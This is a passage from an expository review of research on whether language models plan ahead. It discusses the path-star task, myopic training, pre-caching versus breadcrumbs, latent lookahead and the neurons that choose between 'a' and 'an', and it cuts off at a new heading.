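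In exchange, the tuned models predicted human text less well, even after further training on it. On their own text, they gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Li, Shi and colleagues think the two effects are linked, because a model can work towards a distant goal only if it can predict what it will do on the way. In their view, steering towards familiar passages helps with this, whereas a model of all human text has to keep every possibility open.

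The researchers also trained probes on the hidden states of the smallest Llama 2 model to predict the tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The probes did better on the tuned version than on the base version. But as they point out, the tuned version's text is easier to predict, so its hidden states don't necessarily contain more of a plan.

The anchor spans have a similar explanation. If each of ten words follows the one before with a probability of 0.95, all ten appear together 60% of the time, even if the model chose each word only when it reached it. A fixed order of topics can arise in the same way if a paragraph on performance nearly always follows one on syntax. To show that a blueprint guides the response, researchers would have to intervene on the hidden states. Li, Shi and colleagues didn't do this, and they present the blueprint as a hypothesis. Their questions also called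 for short explanations, which have a more conventional structure than stories.

### Foreshadowing without a plan

A model can improvise a mystery that seems to have been planned from the start. For example, it might mention a brass key in chapter 2 just as a detail of a room. In chapter 9, when the plot requires a way into a safe, the model reads chapter 2 again and has a character use the key. Readers will naturally take the key as foreshadowing, even though the model had not planned the safe when it wrote about the key.

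A model might mention a key because it already represents the safe that the key will open in chapter 2. Another might mention the key without a plan and invent the safe later. The two stories could be identical. An improvising model should leave more unused details, but one with a good memory can find a use for most of them, and a planning model may leave a few unused on purpose. So even a long story without a single contradiction can't establish latent planning. To establish it, researchers need tasks in which improvising fails, or experiments that change the model's hidden state as it writes about the key.

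## Puzzles that cannot be solved without looking ahead

A writer can improvise most of a story, but improvising fails in puzzles where the first symbol of the answer depends on the last and the solver can't change the first symbol after writing it. A model that solves new puzzles of this kind without writing anything down first must have looked ahead. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack lookahead or some other skill that the puzzle needs.

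### Two puzzles for GPT-4

Informal tests in 2023 included two such puzzles for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In one, the prompt defined three functions: f squares a number, g adds 2 and h multiplies by 3. GPT-4 had to combine them to turn 4 into 50. The answer is g(h(f(4))), since 4 squared is 16, three times 16 is 48, and 48 plus 2 is 50. The function applied last is written first, so GPT-4 had to work out how the calculation would end before it wrote anything.

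GPT-4 answered f(g(h(4))), which equals 196, not the required 50. Once it had written the f, it could no longer give a correct answer, because f produces a square and 50 isn't the square of a whole number. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, since it correctly gave 196 when asked for the value of f(g(h(4))). But the prompt contained a solved example that began with f, and GPT-4 may have copied its form.

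The other puzzle was to unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw". GPT-4 kept using "saw" as a verb. "He saw" is a very common pair of words, but after "he saw the", only "broke" is left, and "he saw the broke" makes sense only if "the broke" are people without money. GPT-4 made the same mistake when the scrambled list ended in "saw", so it wasn't just following the order of the list.

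GPT-4 could find the right combination of functions when the prompt told it to try several before answering. Three functions can be ordered in only six ways, so it could write them all out in a few lines. Present reasoning models do this trial and error by default, so a correct answer from one may come from a written search rather than from lookahead inside the network. A few puzzles from 2023 also don't show what present models can do when they answer immediately.

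### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a much more controlled puzzle, the path-star task. Several arms leave a centre, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. In this small example, the centre is 40 and the goal is 94:

```
40 → 12 → 83 →  5
40 → 61 → 27 → 94
40 → 38 →  9 → 70
```

The model gets the nine arrows as a list in random order, not as a drawing, along with the centre and the goal. It has to answer "40 61 27 94". The numbers are random labels, so only the arrows connect 61 with 94.

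Only the first step is hard, because arrows lead from 40 to 12, 61 and 38, and a reader can't tell from the number alone where each arm ends. After that, each node has only one arrow out.

The easy solution is to work backwards. The only arrow into 94 comes from 27, and the only arrow into 27 comes from 61, which is next to the centre. But the model has to do this before it writes 61, so it must work out the end of its answer before the beginning. The function puzzle can be solved in a similar way. Subtracting 2 from 50 gives 48, a third of 48 is 16, and 16 is 4 squared.

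### How copying removes the training signal

Under teacher forcing, the model reads the true answer up to the node it has to predict:

| Answer so far | Next node | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61 | Follow the arrows back from 94 |
| 40 61 | 27 | Find the only arrow that leaves 61 |
| 40 61 27 | 94 | Find the only arrow that leaves 27 |

To predict 27, the model only has to find the arrow that starts at 61 and copy the number at its other end. Transformers learn this kind of copying easily. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

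Copying gives the right answer for every node after the first, but it harms the rest of the training. At the start, the errors at 27 and 94 could push the model towards tracing the path back from the goal, which would also give it 61. Once the model has learned to copy, its loss at those nodes is close to zero and it learns nothing more from them. It can then learn only from the first node, where a model that guesses among three arms has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

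That loss is still lowest for the correct solution, but a partly correct solution does not reduce it, so gradient descent has no small improvements to follow. Suppose the network could use any of ten operations for each step back, such as copying the number before a given node or the number two places before it. A path with four steps back then has 10⁴, or 10,000, possible sequences of operations. A sequence with three correct operations and one wrong one ends at an arbitrary node, so its prediction is no better than a guess.

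Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the first node in this way grows exponentially with the number of steps. They note an exception for a network that tends to repeat one operation at every step, which has only ten candidates to try.

### Accuracy against chance

The experiment used three models: GPT-Mini, a small transformer trained from scratch; Mamba, a recurrent model also trained from scratch; and GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on web text. Each model was trained on 200,000 graphs of a single shape and tested on new graphs of that shape.

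With two arms and five nodes in each path, including the centre, the models found the right path 48.5% to 49.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 19% to 20% with five arms and 8% to 10% with ten, also about what guessing would give. With twenty arms, GPT-Mini and Mamba got nothing right because they couldn't learn the training graphs.

To check that the models were copying, the researchers started the answer with a random neighbour of the centre. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When GPT-Mini received the correct first node, it made very few mistakes even on paths of 40 nodes. The models therefore fail at the first step, whereas in LeCun's argument errors build up gradually.

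Two changes to the training made a large difference. The table shows GPT-2 Large's accuracy in percent.

| Arms | Nodes in path | Chance | Ordinary training | Answer reversed | Revealed nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

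A model that writes the answer in reverse, "94 27 61 40", doesn't need to look ahead, because each node is one lookup away from the node it has just written. The model can make each step back as long as it can write down each result.

For a better test of lookahead, the researchers replaced the revealed nodes with identical dummy tokens, so the model had nothing to copy from and had to predict the whole path from the list of arrows. On a graph with five arms, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as it would if it were working back from the goal. It then had to work out the rest of the path internally before it wrote the first node. Extra computation can't explain this result, because the network predicts the first node with the same layers as before.

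Even with this method, GPT-2 Large scored zero on the graphs with the longest paths and those with twenty arms, GPT-Mini solved only the easiest graph, and Mamba solved none. In most of these cases, the model couldn't learn even the training graphs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested whether copying is a bad habit that keeps the network from learning the right solution. They trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, with no later nodes to copy, and it still scored at chance. So the first node is hard to learn by itself, and the later nodes would have helped if copying hadn't made them too easy to predict.

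Addition has a similar difficulty. The sum 457 + 542 is 999, while 457 + 543 is 1000, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer. GPT-Mini learned three-digit addition from the fewest examples when it wrote the answer backwards. It needed more examples when the digits normally revealed during training were hidden, and the most with ordinary training.

### From star graphs to stories

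Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same thing happens with stories. In their example, Alex is trying to overthrow an evil king when his friend Bob attacks him. Bob loses and reveals as he dies that he was a double agent who had failed on purpose. The story's author must have known this before writing the attack.

During training, a model reads the attack and most of the confession before it predicts the explanation, so it can learn to deduce the explanation from that text and may never learn to prepare for it. The researchers expect such a model to write arbitrary betrayals and then improvise excuses for them. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

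There is good reason to doubt that ordinary text is as hard to learn from as the path-star task. In that task every arm is equally likely, and a model gains nothing until it can trace the whole path. Ordinary text is full of partial cues. In a spy story where Bob fakes a betrayal, he might hesitate or miss an easy shot. A model that has learned only that sudden betrayals in spy stories are often faked could predict his poor aim a little better. Learning each cue lowers the loss slightly, so the model can improve gradually during training.

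But partial cues can also let a model predict the next word without looking ahead. For example, it can learn how often "an" appears in sentences about breakfast without representing any fruit that might follow. The path-star task removes such shortcuts for predicting the first node, so it is a clean test of lookahead but a poor model of how language models learn from prose.

Text also contains similar links at many distances. A double agent may confess in the next sentence or three chapters later. The path-star training data, by contrast, contained no easy version of the problem, because every graph had the same shape and every goal was at the end of an arm.

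### Principle or supervision

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) argues that the models fail because of their training examples, and that next-token prediction can solve the task if the examples let a model learn it in parts.

Frydenlund trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on graphs with two to five arms and paths of 5 to 15 nodes. The models saw new graphs throughout training, so they couldn't memorise a fixed set. With ordinary training they still failed on a graph of only nine nodes. Several changes made the task learnable, at least on small graphs.

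One approach was to hide some of the revealed nodes. If the model has to predict 27 in "40 61 27 94" without seeing 61, it can't copy, but it can take one step back from 94. To predict 61, it has to take two steps back. The model can learn to take one step first and then build on that.

Another change was to let the goal be any node on the arm. If the goal is 61, the first step is the goal itself. If the goal is 27, the model has to work back one step from the goal, and if it is 94, two steps. The model can still copy the later nodes, as in ordinary training. So copying needn't stop the model from learning the problem if the training examples include shorter versions of it.

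The results also depended on details of the setup. In the original task, the arrows come in random order, but a transformer can pass information only forwards through its input. When Frydenlund kept each arm's arrows in order and only mixed the arms together, models with ordinary training could solve small graphs. Some of the difficulty therefore came from the order in which the puzzle listed its arrows. Moving the goal to different places on the arm worked far less well in a setup closer to the original, with a fixed set of training graphs, succeeding in only 3 of 20 trials.

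Frydenlund had models first write down the two ends of every arm in pairs, such as 12 with 5, 38 with 70 and 61 with 94. Only 4 of 80 trials succeeded. Many models learned which nodes begin an arm and which end one, but couldn't match them up. Once a model has written 12, it has already picked its arm and only has to follow the arrows to 5. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the arm rather than planning. The original task still needs lookahead, since the first node depends on the goal, but models may fail at it more because they struggle with chains of lookups than because they struggle with choosing between possible paths.

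These results refute the claim that next-token prediction can't learn the task at all. But every method worked less well as the graphs grew, and Frydenlund can't say why breaking the task into parts is necessary, so the results don't show that next-token prediction learns lookahead efficiently. One of the more successful methods also changed the training objective, by making the model rank all the remaining nodes of the path instead of predicting only the next one.

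### Training on rearranged text

Other researchers have tried to teach lookahead directly, but many of their methods also give the network more computation, which makes it hard to tell what caused any improvement. Du and colleagues raised this problem about their own lookahead model in 2023. The model beat an ordinary transformer of the same depth on logic puzzles, but the ordinary transformer caught up when given one extra layer.

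Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, change the training text but not the network. They copy a later passage and insert it earlier, between two special markers. For the path-star example, the answer could become "40 [27] 61 27 94", where the brackets stand for the markers. Half of the training examples stay in their normal order. After training, the model can answer as usual, or the user can insert the opening marker and have the model write its own subgoal before continuing.

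Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, was trained on 200,000 graphs of each shape. After ordinary training, it scored at chance. After training on rearranged text, it perfectly solved graphs with two, five and twenty arms when the paths had five nodes, even if it answered immediately. It used no more computation to answer than the ordinary model did, so the improvement must come from what it had learned. To get the first node right every time, it had to use the goal at the far end of the path.

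Longer paths gave a different result. With two arms and ten nodes in each path, the model still scored 50% when it answered at once, but 91% when it first wrote a subgoal. Writing the subgoal may have helped because it gave the model a plan to read, or because the model ran more steps of computation before choosing the first node. A test in which the model writes meaningless tokens instead of a subgoal could separate these explanations.

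Model size also matters. Llama-3.2-3B, with roughly three times as many parameters, solved the five-node paths with two and five arms after ordinary next-token training, without writing anything first. It still scored at chance with twenty arms and on the ten-node paths. After training on rearranged text, it solved all of these without the written subgoal that had helped the smaller model. Its success after ordinary training is further evidence that next-token prediction doesn't rule out lookahead, though the model may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

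The method also helped on a task with many decision points, in which the model writes out the steps of an algorithm that finds connected groups in a graph. On 15-node graphs, it raised accuracy from 27% to 48% when the model answered directly, and to 51% when the model wrote a subgoal first.

The results for stories were less encouraging. The researchers trained models on Eldan and Li's children's stories and had GPT-4 compare the models' writing. When the user specified a later sentence as a goal, GPT-4 preferred the new model's stories 76.5% of the time to those of an ordinary model given a few examples in its prompt. But the user had done the looking ahead, and the model only had to remember the goal and write towards it. When neither model was given a goal, GPT-4 preferred the new model's stories only 40.4% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the stories' endings and saw no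 loss of coherence, but there was no sign that the training improved stories written without a goal.

### Lookahead in the hidden state

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) have the model look ahead without writing. After reading a puzzle, the model feeds its last hidden state back into itself as if it were another token, instead of turning it into an output token as usual. It repeats this a set number of times. Training makes each resulting state predict a different token of the answer, in order. The states can also exchange information in both directions, so a later state can change an earlier one. The model writes its first token only after these steps.

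Sudoku shows why this might help. Suppose the first blank in a row could be 1 or 3, but a later blank in the same row can only be 3. The first blank must then be 1. A model that fills in the blanks from left to right can get the first one right only if it has taken the later one into account.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers from scratch on four kinds of puzzle. In ProsQA, the model has to find which of two nodes a starting node leads to. As a control for extra computation, they trained another version with "pause" tokens, dummy tokens that give the network more positions to compute with but carry no information. Accuracy in percent was:

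| Puzzle | Ordinary training | With pause tokens | With latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

On the small Sudokus, pause tokens alone gave about half of the gain. On the large ones, pause tokens gave no gain, while latent lookahead nearly tripled the accuracy. The maze result means little because the test had only 200 mazes and the gain over ordinary training was six.

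Pause tokens aren't a perfect control, since the network processes them all in parallel, whereas latent lookahead runs the network repeatedly. Noci and colleagues therefore also tried deeper models. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved 80.0% of the small Sudokus, and the best ordinary transformer, with 16 layers, solved 82.4%. Latent lookahead solved 89% with 15 passes through two layers, which takes about as much computation as 30 layers.

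Another version used the same repeated passes but trained only the last hidden state to predict a token. It did better than ordinary training but worse than the full method, so some of the gain comes from the repeated passes and some from training the hidden states to predict later parts of the answer.

Adding latent lookahead to models already trained on ordinary text helped much less. OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, improved at best from 38.0% to 39.0% on school mathematics problems. On five-option multiple-choice problems, its score rose from 24.0% to 26.8% in one setting and fell to 23.0% in another, all close to the 20% expected from guessing. Each result came from a single training run.

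Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead, so they would gain less from latent lookahead. They also say that such models seem to struggle to learn the new method. The second explanation fits their Sudoku results better. A small Qwen2.5 model solved very few Sudokus after ordinary training and no more with latent lookahead. If it could already look ahead well in Sudoku, it should have solved many more after ordinary training.

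## What a model's hidden states carry for later words

Noci and colleagues used special training to make hidden states predict later parts of an answer. The hidden states of ordinary language models also contain some information about later tokens, although these models are trained to predict only the next token at each position. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Future Lens*. According to the summary of such work in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024), linear probes can predict a model's later outputs to some extent, and changing its hidden states changes those outputs in predictable ways.

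Probes can predict exact words only a short way ahead, and Ma and Rui's had lost their advantage by eight tokens ahead. Less specific properties may be readable from further away. Dong and colleagues (2025) probed the state at the end of a prompt for properties of the response the model was about to write, such as which animal a story would introduce, and interpreted success as evidence of planning.

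Hanna and Ameisen repeated this experiment in their animal test. Their probes for Llama-3 8B scored far above the 0.25 or so expected from guessing each of the four animals as often as it occurs, so the state contains information about the animal. But a first sentence about a pond makes a frog more likely than a fox, and a probe that can detect the pond will often predict the right animal before the model has selected one.

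Hanna and Ameisen patched in the state from another prompt and required the new sentence to begin with the same word as that prompt's continuation. Even then, the animal changed in fewer than 30% of cases, including changes to an animal that neither prompt had produced. They make the same objection to work that decodes the topic of a paragraph just before the model starts writing it.

### Preparation and by-products

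Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why a hidden state might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with a later prediction, even though it is useless for the current one. Working out "Austin" as early as "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" would be an example. Breadcrumbs are information the model computes for the current prediction that also helps with a later one. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model at "keys" can immediately use the fact that the noun is plural, since "are" could come next. The same information is still there when the model reaches "cabinet" and has to choose the verb.

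Next-token training can reward pre-caching because later positions read earlier hidden states. If the model predicts "Austin" poorly after "is", training can correct the error by changing what the network computes at "Texas".

Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and θᵢ the network's weights as used at position i. Every position uses the same weights, so the gradient, which tells training how to adjust them, is a double sum:

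Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i. The terms with j > i change the computation at position i to improve a later prediction, which produces pre-caching. A text with 64 positions has 64 terms with j = i and 2,016 with j > i, but these counts don't measure the terms' size. In the path-star task, copying removed the training signal that the j > i terms provide.

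Wu and colleagues remove the terms with j > i in what they call myopic training, so errors at later positions no longer affect how the network computes earlier states. The network still learns to use those states as well as it can when it predicts later words. Any useful information in them is a breadcrumb, meaning that the network computed it to predict the next word at the earlier position. The myopia gap is the best myopic model's loss minus the best ordinary model's loss.

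They also prove that, under certain conditions, myopic training produces a network whose computation is the best one for current predictions, given the earlier states. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex, so it has a single lowest point that every downhill path reaches. A real language model's loss is not strongly convex, so the argument depends mainly on the experiments.

### A task that rewards preparation

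To check that a transformer can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task with numbers instead of words. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the right output is xₙ. If it is on, the right output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

The sine of the current number is never part of the current output, so computing it can only help with later outputs. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine in its first layer as the number arrives, then collect ten of them in its second. If the first layer doesn't do this, the second has to compute all ten sines at once from the raw numbers, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

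The table gives the loss divided by p because the hard case occurs only with probability p. The second column, calculated from p, is the chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine.

| p | Chance that a sine is never used | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

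At p = 1, the myopic network had a loss of 1.26, the same as a network that always outputs zero, so it had learned nothing useful. The ordinary network did well even at p = 0.01, where nine in ten sines are never used.

Linear probes confirmed how the ordinary network did this by recovering sin(10xₙ) from the state after the first layer. A linear probe can't compute this sine from xₙ, because the correlation between the two is almost zero, so the network must have computed it. This avoids the weakness of the animal probes, which may have derived the answer from other information in the state.

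Pre-caching may also explain how networks benefit from dummy tokens, such as the pause tokens that Noci and colleagues used as a control. The model doesn't need to predict anything useful at a dummy token, so any computation there can help only at later positions. Wu and colleagues found some evidence for this in multiplication problems padded with zeros.

### About fifty words of ordinary text

Ordinary text gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages, each cut to 64 tokens, or very roughly fifty words. Their losses on new passages, in nats per token, were:

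| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Second network reading the ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats, so the ordinary model gives the right token about 13% more probability on a typical prediction. Access to earlier tokens has a much larger effect, lowering the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats and the myopic model's by 1.93. The myopic model therefore keeps about 94% of the benefit of earlier text, even though it computes each state only for its own next token. This is why Wu and colleagues favour breadcrumbs as the main explanation for small models.

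The gap could be small even if the model devoted much of its capacity to pre-caching. If preparing for later tokens raised the loss on current predictions by 0.50 nats and lowered it on later ones by 0.62, the gap would be only 0.12. The second network in the table is a test for this. It reads earlier states from the finished ordinary model and can devote all its own computation to the next token. Its loss was only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary model's current predictions very little worse. The ordinary model may still prepare for later tokens, since some preparation may have almost no effect on current predictions.

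The average also doesn't show whether the 0.12 nats come from many tokens that benefit a little or a few that benefit a lot. Choices like the article in the breakfast example are rare, so even making them much better barely changes the average. A model could therefore prepare well for some important words and still have a small myopia gap.

Wu and colleagues also measured the loss at each position in passages from books. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where it has little earlier text to draw on and can use all its computation to predict the next token. It fell behind the ordinary model as the passage went on.

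A test with 64 tokens can't show how this trend continues in longer text. The contradictions in the ConStory-Bench stories span far greater distances than any sequence in this experiment. Over several pages, the gap might grow because a prepared state can help at more later positions. It might also level off because longer text contains more breadcrumbs.

To study larger models, Wu and colleagues tested eight from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the myopia gap grew with size. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest of these models.

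That conclusion is less secure than the GPT-2 result, because the Pythia experiments started with finished models and trained them further on 640 million tokens, with or without the later gradient terms. The finished models had already learned to pre-cache wherever it helped, and myopic training had only a short time to replace that pre-caching. Part of the growing gap may therefore reflect how much a large model has to relearn, rather than how badly a myopic one would do with full training. The largest Pythia model tested, at 2.8 billion parameters, is also less than a fiftieth of GPT-3's size.

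### Features with no immediate use

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A network uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature because it helps at some positions, it will often compute that feature at others where it has no use. A feature that doesn't help predict the next token therefore didn't necessarily develop to help predict a later one.

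In one study, researchers trained a transformer to predict the next move in random games of Othello, a board game in which the position determines the legal moves. At any point, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal. Probes could still read who held those squares from the model's hidden states, though less well than for squares that do affect the legal moves.

Rofin and colleagues then repeated the training run and traced how much each part of the gradient contributed to these features. For the irrelevant squares, the loss on the immediate next move had no measurable effect. The 95% interval was 0.55 to 3.05 on their scale for pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing. Circuit sharing therefore probably contributed more than pre-caching, although they analyzed a single training run and measured only the 16 central squares.

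Another experiment shows when pre-caching helps. The input starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the rest repeats whichever token most often followed "A" in the random part. A two-layer transformer can solve this by marking each token that comes after an "A" in its first layer and counting the marked tokens in its second. The marks don't help predict the next random token. Ordinary models got the first token of the answer right 99% of the time and myopic ones 76%. When the task was just to find the most common token, which requires no marks, myopic models did as well as ordinary ones.

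Rofin and colleagues also trained small four-layer models on 64-token excerpts from children's stories of the kind Eldan and Li created. The average loss was 2.53 nats with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 nats is more than six times the gap Wu and colleagues found with excerpts of the same length.

The two results do not easily fit a simple rule that pre-caching grows with model size, because the much smaller network has the larger gap. But the experiments differ in several other ways. GPT-2's design has twelve layers, and a deeper network may leave more useful by-products for later positions. Wu and colleagues also trained for about 9,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for the story models, so the myopic story models may just have been slower to learn. The story collection also uses simple, repetitive language, and copying a repeated phrase is easier if the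 network has marked what came before each word, as in the "A" task. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

Pre-caching made little difference to grammatical features, since probes could recover parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from both kinds of model. It mattered more for a feature that records how far into the original story a token comes, which the ordinary model learned partly through the later gradient terms. Information about whether a story is near its end might well help a model write one.

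Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching, but their evidence is the loss, which combines grammar, word choice and everything else. The loss doesn't show that the myopic models contradicted themselves more or wrote worse endings.

### Which features predict the next few words

Rofin and colleagues couldn't repeat the training of a large model, so they estimated pre-caching in a finished one, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They set each feature to zero at a token where it was strongly active and recorded how much the model's predictions changed over the following tokens. Their measure is

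Q = (total change at later tokens) / (change at the next token).

A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, so almost all of its effect was on the next token. A feature for colons and other punctuation had a Q of 757, and one for class and method definitions in code had a Q of 13,711. Features with very high or very low Q often related to code or other formal text. An early line of code can determine what is allowed many lines later, so code is a natural place for pre-caching.

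To test whether high-Q features are the ones that carry later words, they trained linear maps that use a hidden state to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. They then measured how closely each of roughly 14,600 features aligned with the directions the maps relied on. At every distance tested, high-Q features aligned less closely than features that mainly affect the next token. They should have aligned most closely if pre-caching explained why probes can read later tokens.

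Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, which is right for exact words a few places ahead. For example, a feature that represents the topic of a sentence helps with the next word and the three after it. But the maps are a narrow test, because a feature that records an open bracket may affect a token forty places later and do nothing for the next five. The maps also minimise average error over a broad collection of text, so a feature active only in certain kinds of code has little influence on them. And Q describes the finished model, so it can only suggest why training produced a feature.

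The Gemma result therefore doesn't contradict the growing myopia gap in Pythia. Pre-cached features may lower the loss of a model this size even if they contain little information about the exact words that come next.

### How far ahead the computation reaches

Preparation may depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how far ahead a model prepares in two very different tasks. They compared the model's computation on a prompt with its final hidden states at each later token it writes. These states contain too many numbers to compare directly, so a separate network first compresses the prompt's computation into one of 256 codes and each later state into one of 64.

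They then calculated the mutual information between the codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

The mutual information between the two codes is zero if they are unrelated. It is ln 64, or about 4.16 nats, if all 64 later codes are equally common and the prompt's code determines which one occurs. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each value by the largest in the same experiment, so their results show how the information changes with distance but not its absolute amount.

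One task used an artificial language with 64 symbols and fixed grammatical rules. The model's computation on the prompt was most informative about the first symbol it wrote, and only about a fifth as informative about the symbol ten positions later. A model with more than twice as many parameters showed the same rapid decline.

The other task was to find a path through a random graph from a start node to a goal. On short paths, with two nodes to fill in, the prompt's computation was more informative about the second node than about the first. This is consistent with working backward from the goal, which is next to the second node. On longer paths, with four nodes to fill in, the information also stayed high instead of fading steadily.

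The short puzzles are good evidence of lookahead. Each has four long arms leaving the start, two of which reach the goal, so picking an arm at random would succeed at most half the time. A model with ordinary next-token training found a correct path in 92% of cases. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models did no better than guessing on their graphs, but they were trained on 200,000 examples, while Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used 16 million examples and very short paths.

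The results on the longer puzzles are less convincing. Two of the three long arms in these puzzles reach the goal, so a model that picked an arm at random and followed it perfectly would succeed two thirds of the time. The model trained on next-token prediction solved 60%. A version trained to predict two tokens at a time solved 85%, so it must have used the goal in at least some of its choices.

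Models also kept some information about a correct path they didn't take. On short puzzles, the next-token model's computation on the prompt had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct path as with a path that led nowhere. On long puzzles, the ratio was 1.45.

None of these measurements involves changing a hidden state, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The prompt lists the whole graph, so some of the shared information may come from the puzzle rather than from any work the model did on it. The codes are also coarse. For the short puzzles, each code stands for nearly 600,000 numbers on average, and the numbers reconstructed from it had a relative error of 75%.

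For web text, the analysis mainly compared how informative earlier layers and stretches of text were about the model's next decisions. The last layers and the most recent 16 tokens were the most informative, though text further back also carried some information. This is evidence about memory, so it doesn't show whether a model writing prose prepares ten words ahead, as in the path puzzles, or only two or three.

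### Preparing and looking ahead

These studies partly measure different things, and pre-caching isn't the same as lookahead. A model can prepare for later predictions by organising what it has already read. Every sine in Wu and colleagues' task is a function of a number the network has just received, and a mark for "the previous token was A" describes the past. Both are pre-cached, yet neither says anything about text to come. Conversely, a feature can represent a later word and help with the current one:

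| Feature | Helps with the next token? | About a word not yet written? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "apple", at "ate" in "she ate an apple" | Yes, it favours "an" | Yes | Breadcrumb |
| "Austin", at "Texas" | No | Yes | Pre-caching |
| "The noun is plural", at "keys" | Yes | No | Breadcrumb |
| "The previous token was A", among random tokens | No | No | Pre-caching |

A probe for later words could detect a feature for either "apple" or "Austin", but it wouldn't show what the feature does. Q would be high for the "Austin" feature and low for an "apple" feature that mainly affected the choice between "a" and "an". Under Hanna and Ameisen's strict definition, the "apple" feature would count as planning in this case and the "Austin" feature probably wouldn't.

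Myopic training can remove the "Austin" feature, but it does not discourage the "apple" feature, because representing the fruit at "ate" lowers the loss on the next token. The size of the myopia gap, small in GPT-2 and large in the story models, is therefore not evidence for or against lookahead of the "apple" kind.

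## Choosing between "a" and "an" before the noun

The choice between "a" and "an" is the simplest case in which English grammar makes a word depend on a later one. There are only two options, and the next word determines which is correct, so it is possible to trace much of what a network does when it chooses. Correct articles alone are weak evidence that a model looks ahead, as the breakfast example showed.

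### A neuron for "an"

In 2023, entrants in a research hackathon looked for the part of GPT-2 that makes it write "an". They had trouble finding a prompt after which "an" was the most likely next word, and gave up on the smallest version. For GPT-2 Large, they found one in which somebody climbs a pear tree and picks a pear, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%.

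When the researchers changed "apple" to "lemon" in the prompt, the model predicted "a". They then reran the lemon prompt, each time setting one neuron (a single unit of the network) to the value it had with the apple prompt. One neuron near the end of the network restored half of the original preference for "an" over "a". Its output directly makes the model more likely to predict "an". In about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model predicted "an" more often when this neuron was more active.

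This neuron raises the probability of "an" whenever something earlier in the network activates it, but it doesn't represent apples or vowel sounds. Here, the word "apple", already in the prompt, caused the activation. The model may have predicted that the fruit would be an apple and chosen the article to fit, or it may have learned that "an" becomes more likely once a text has mentioned an apple. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it shows that the model responds to context but not whether it looks ahead.

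The researchers also noticed that "an" occurred about 12,000 times in the text but was the model's top prediction only about 1,500 times. They took this as a sign that GPT-2 predicts "an" too rarely, but even a perfect predictor would rank "an" first less often than it occurs. In the breakfast example, "an" comes next 45% of the time but would never be the top prediction, because "a" is always more likely.

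### Accountants and dogs

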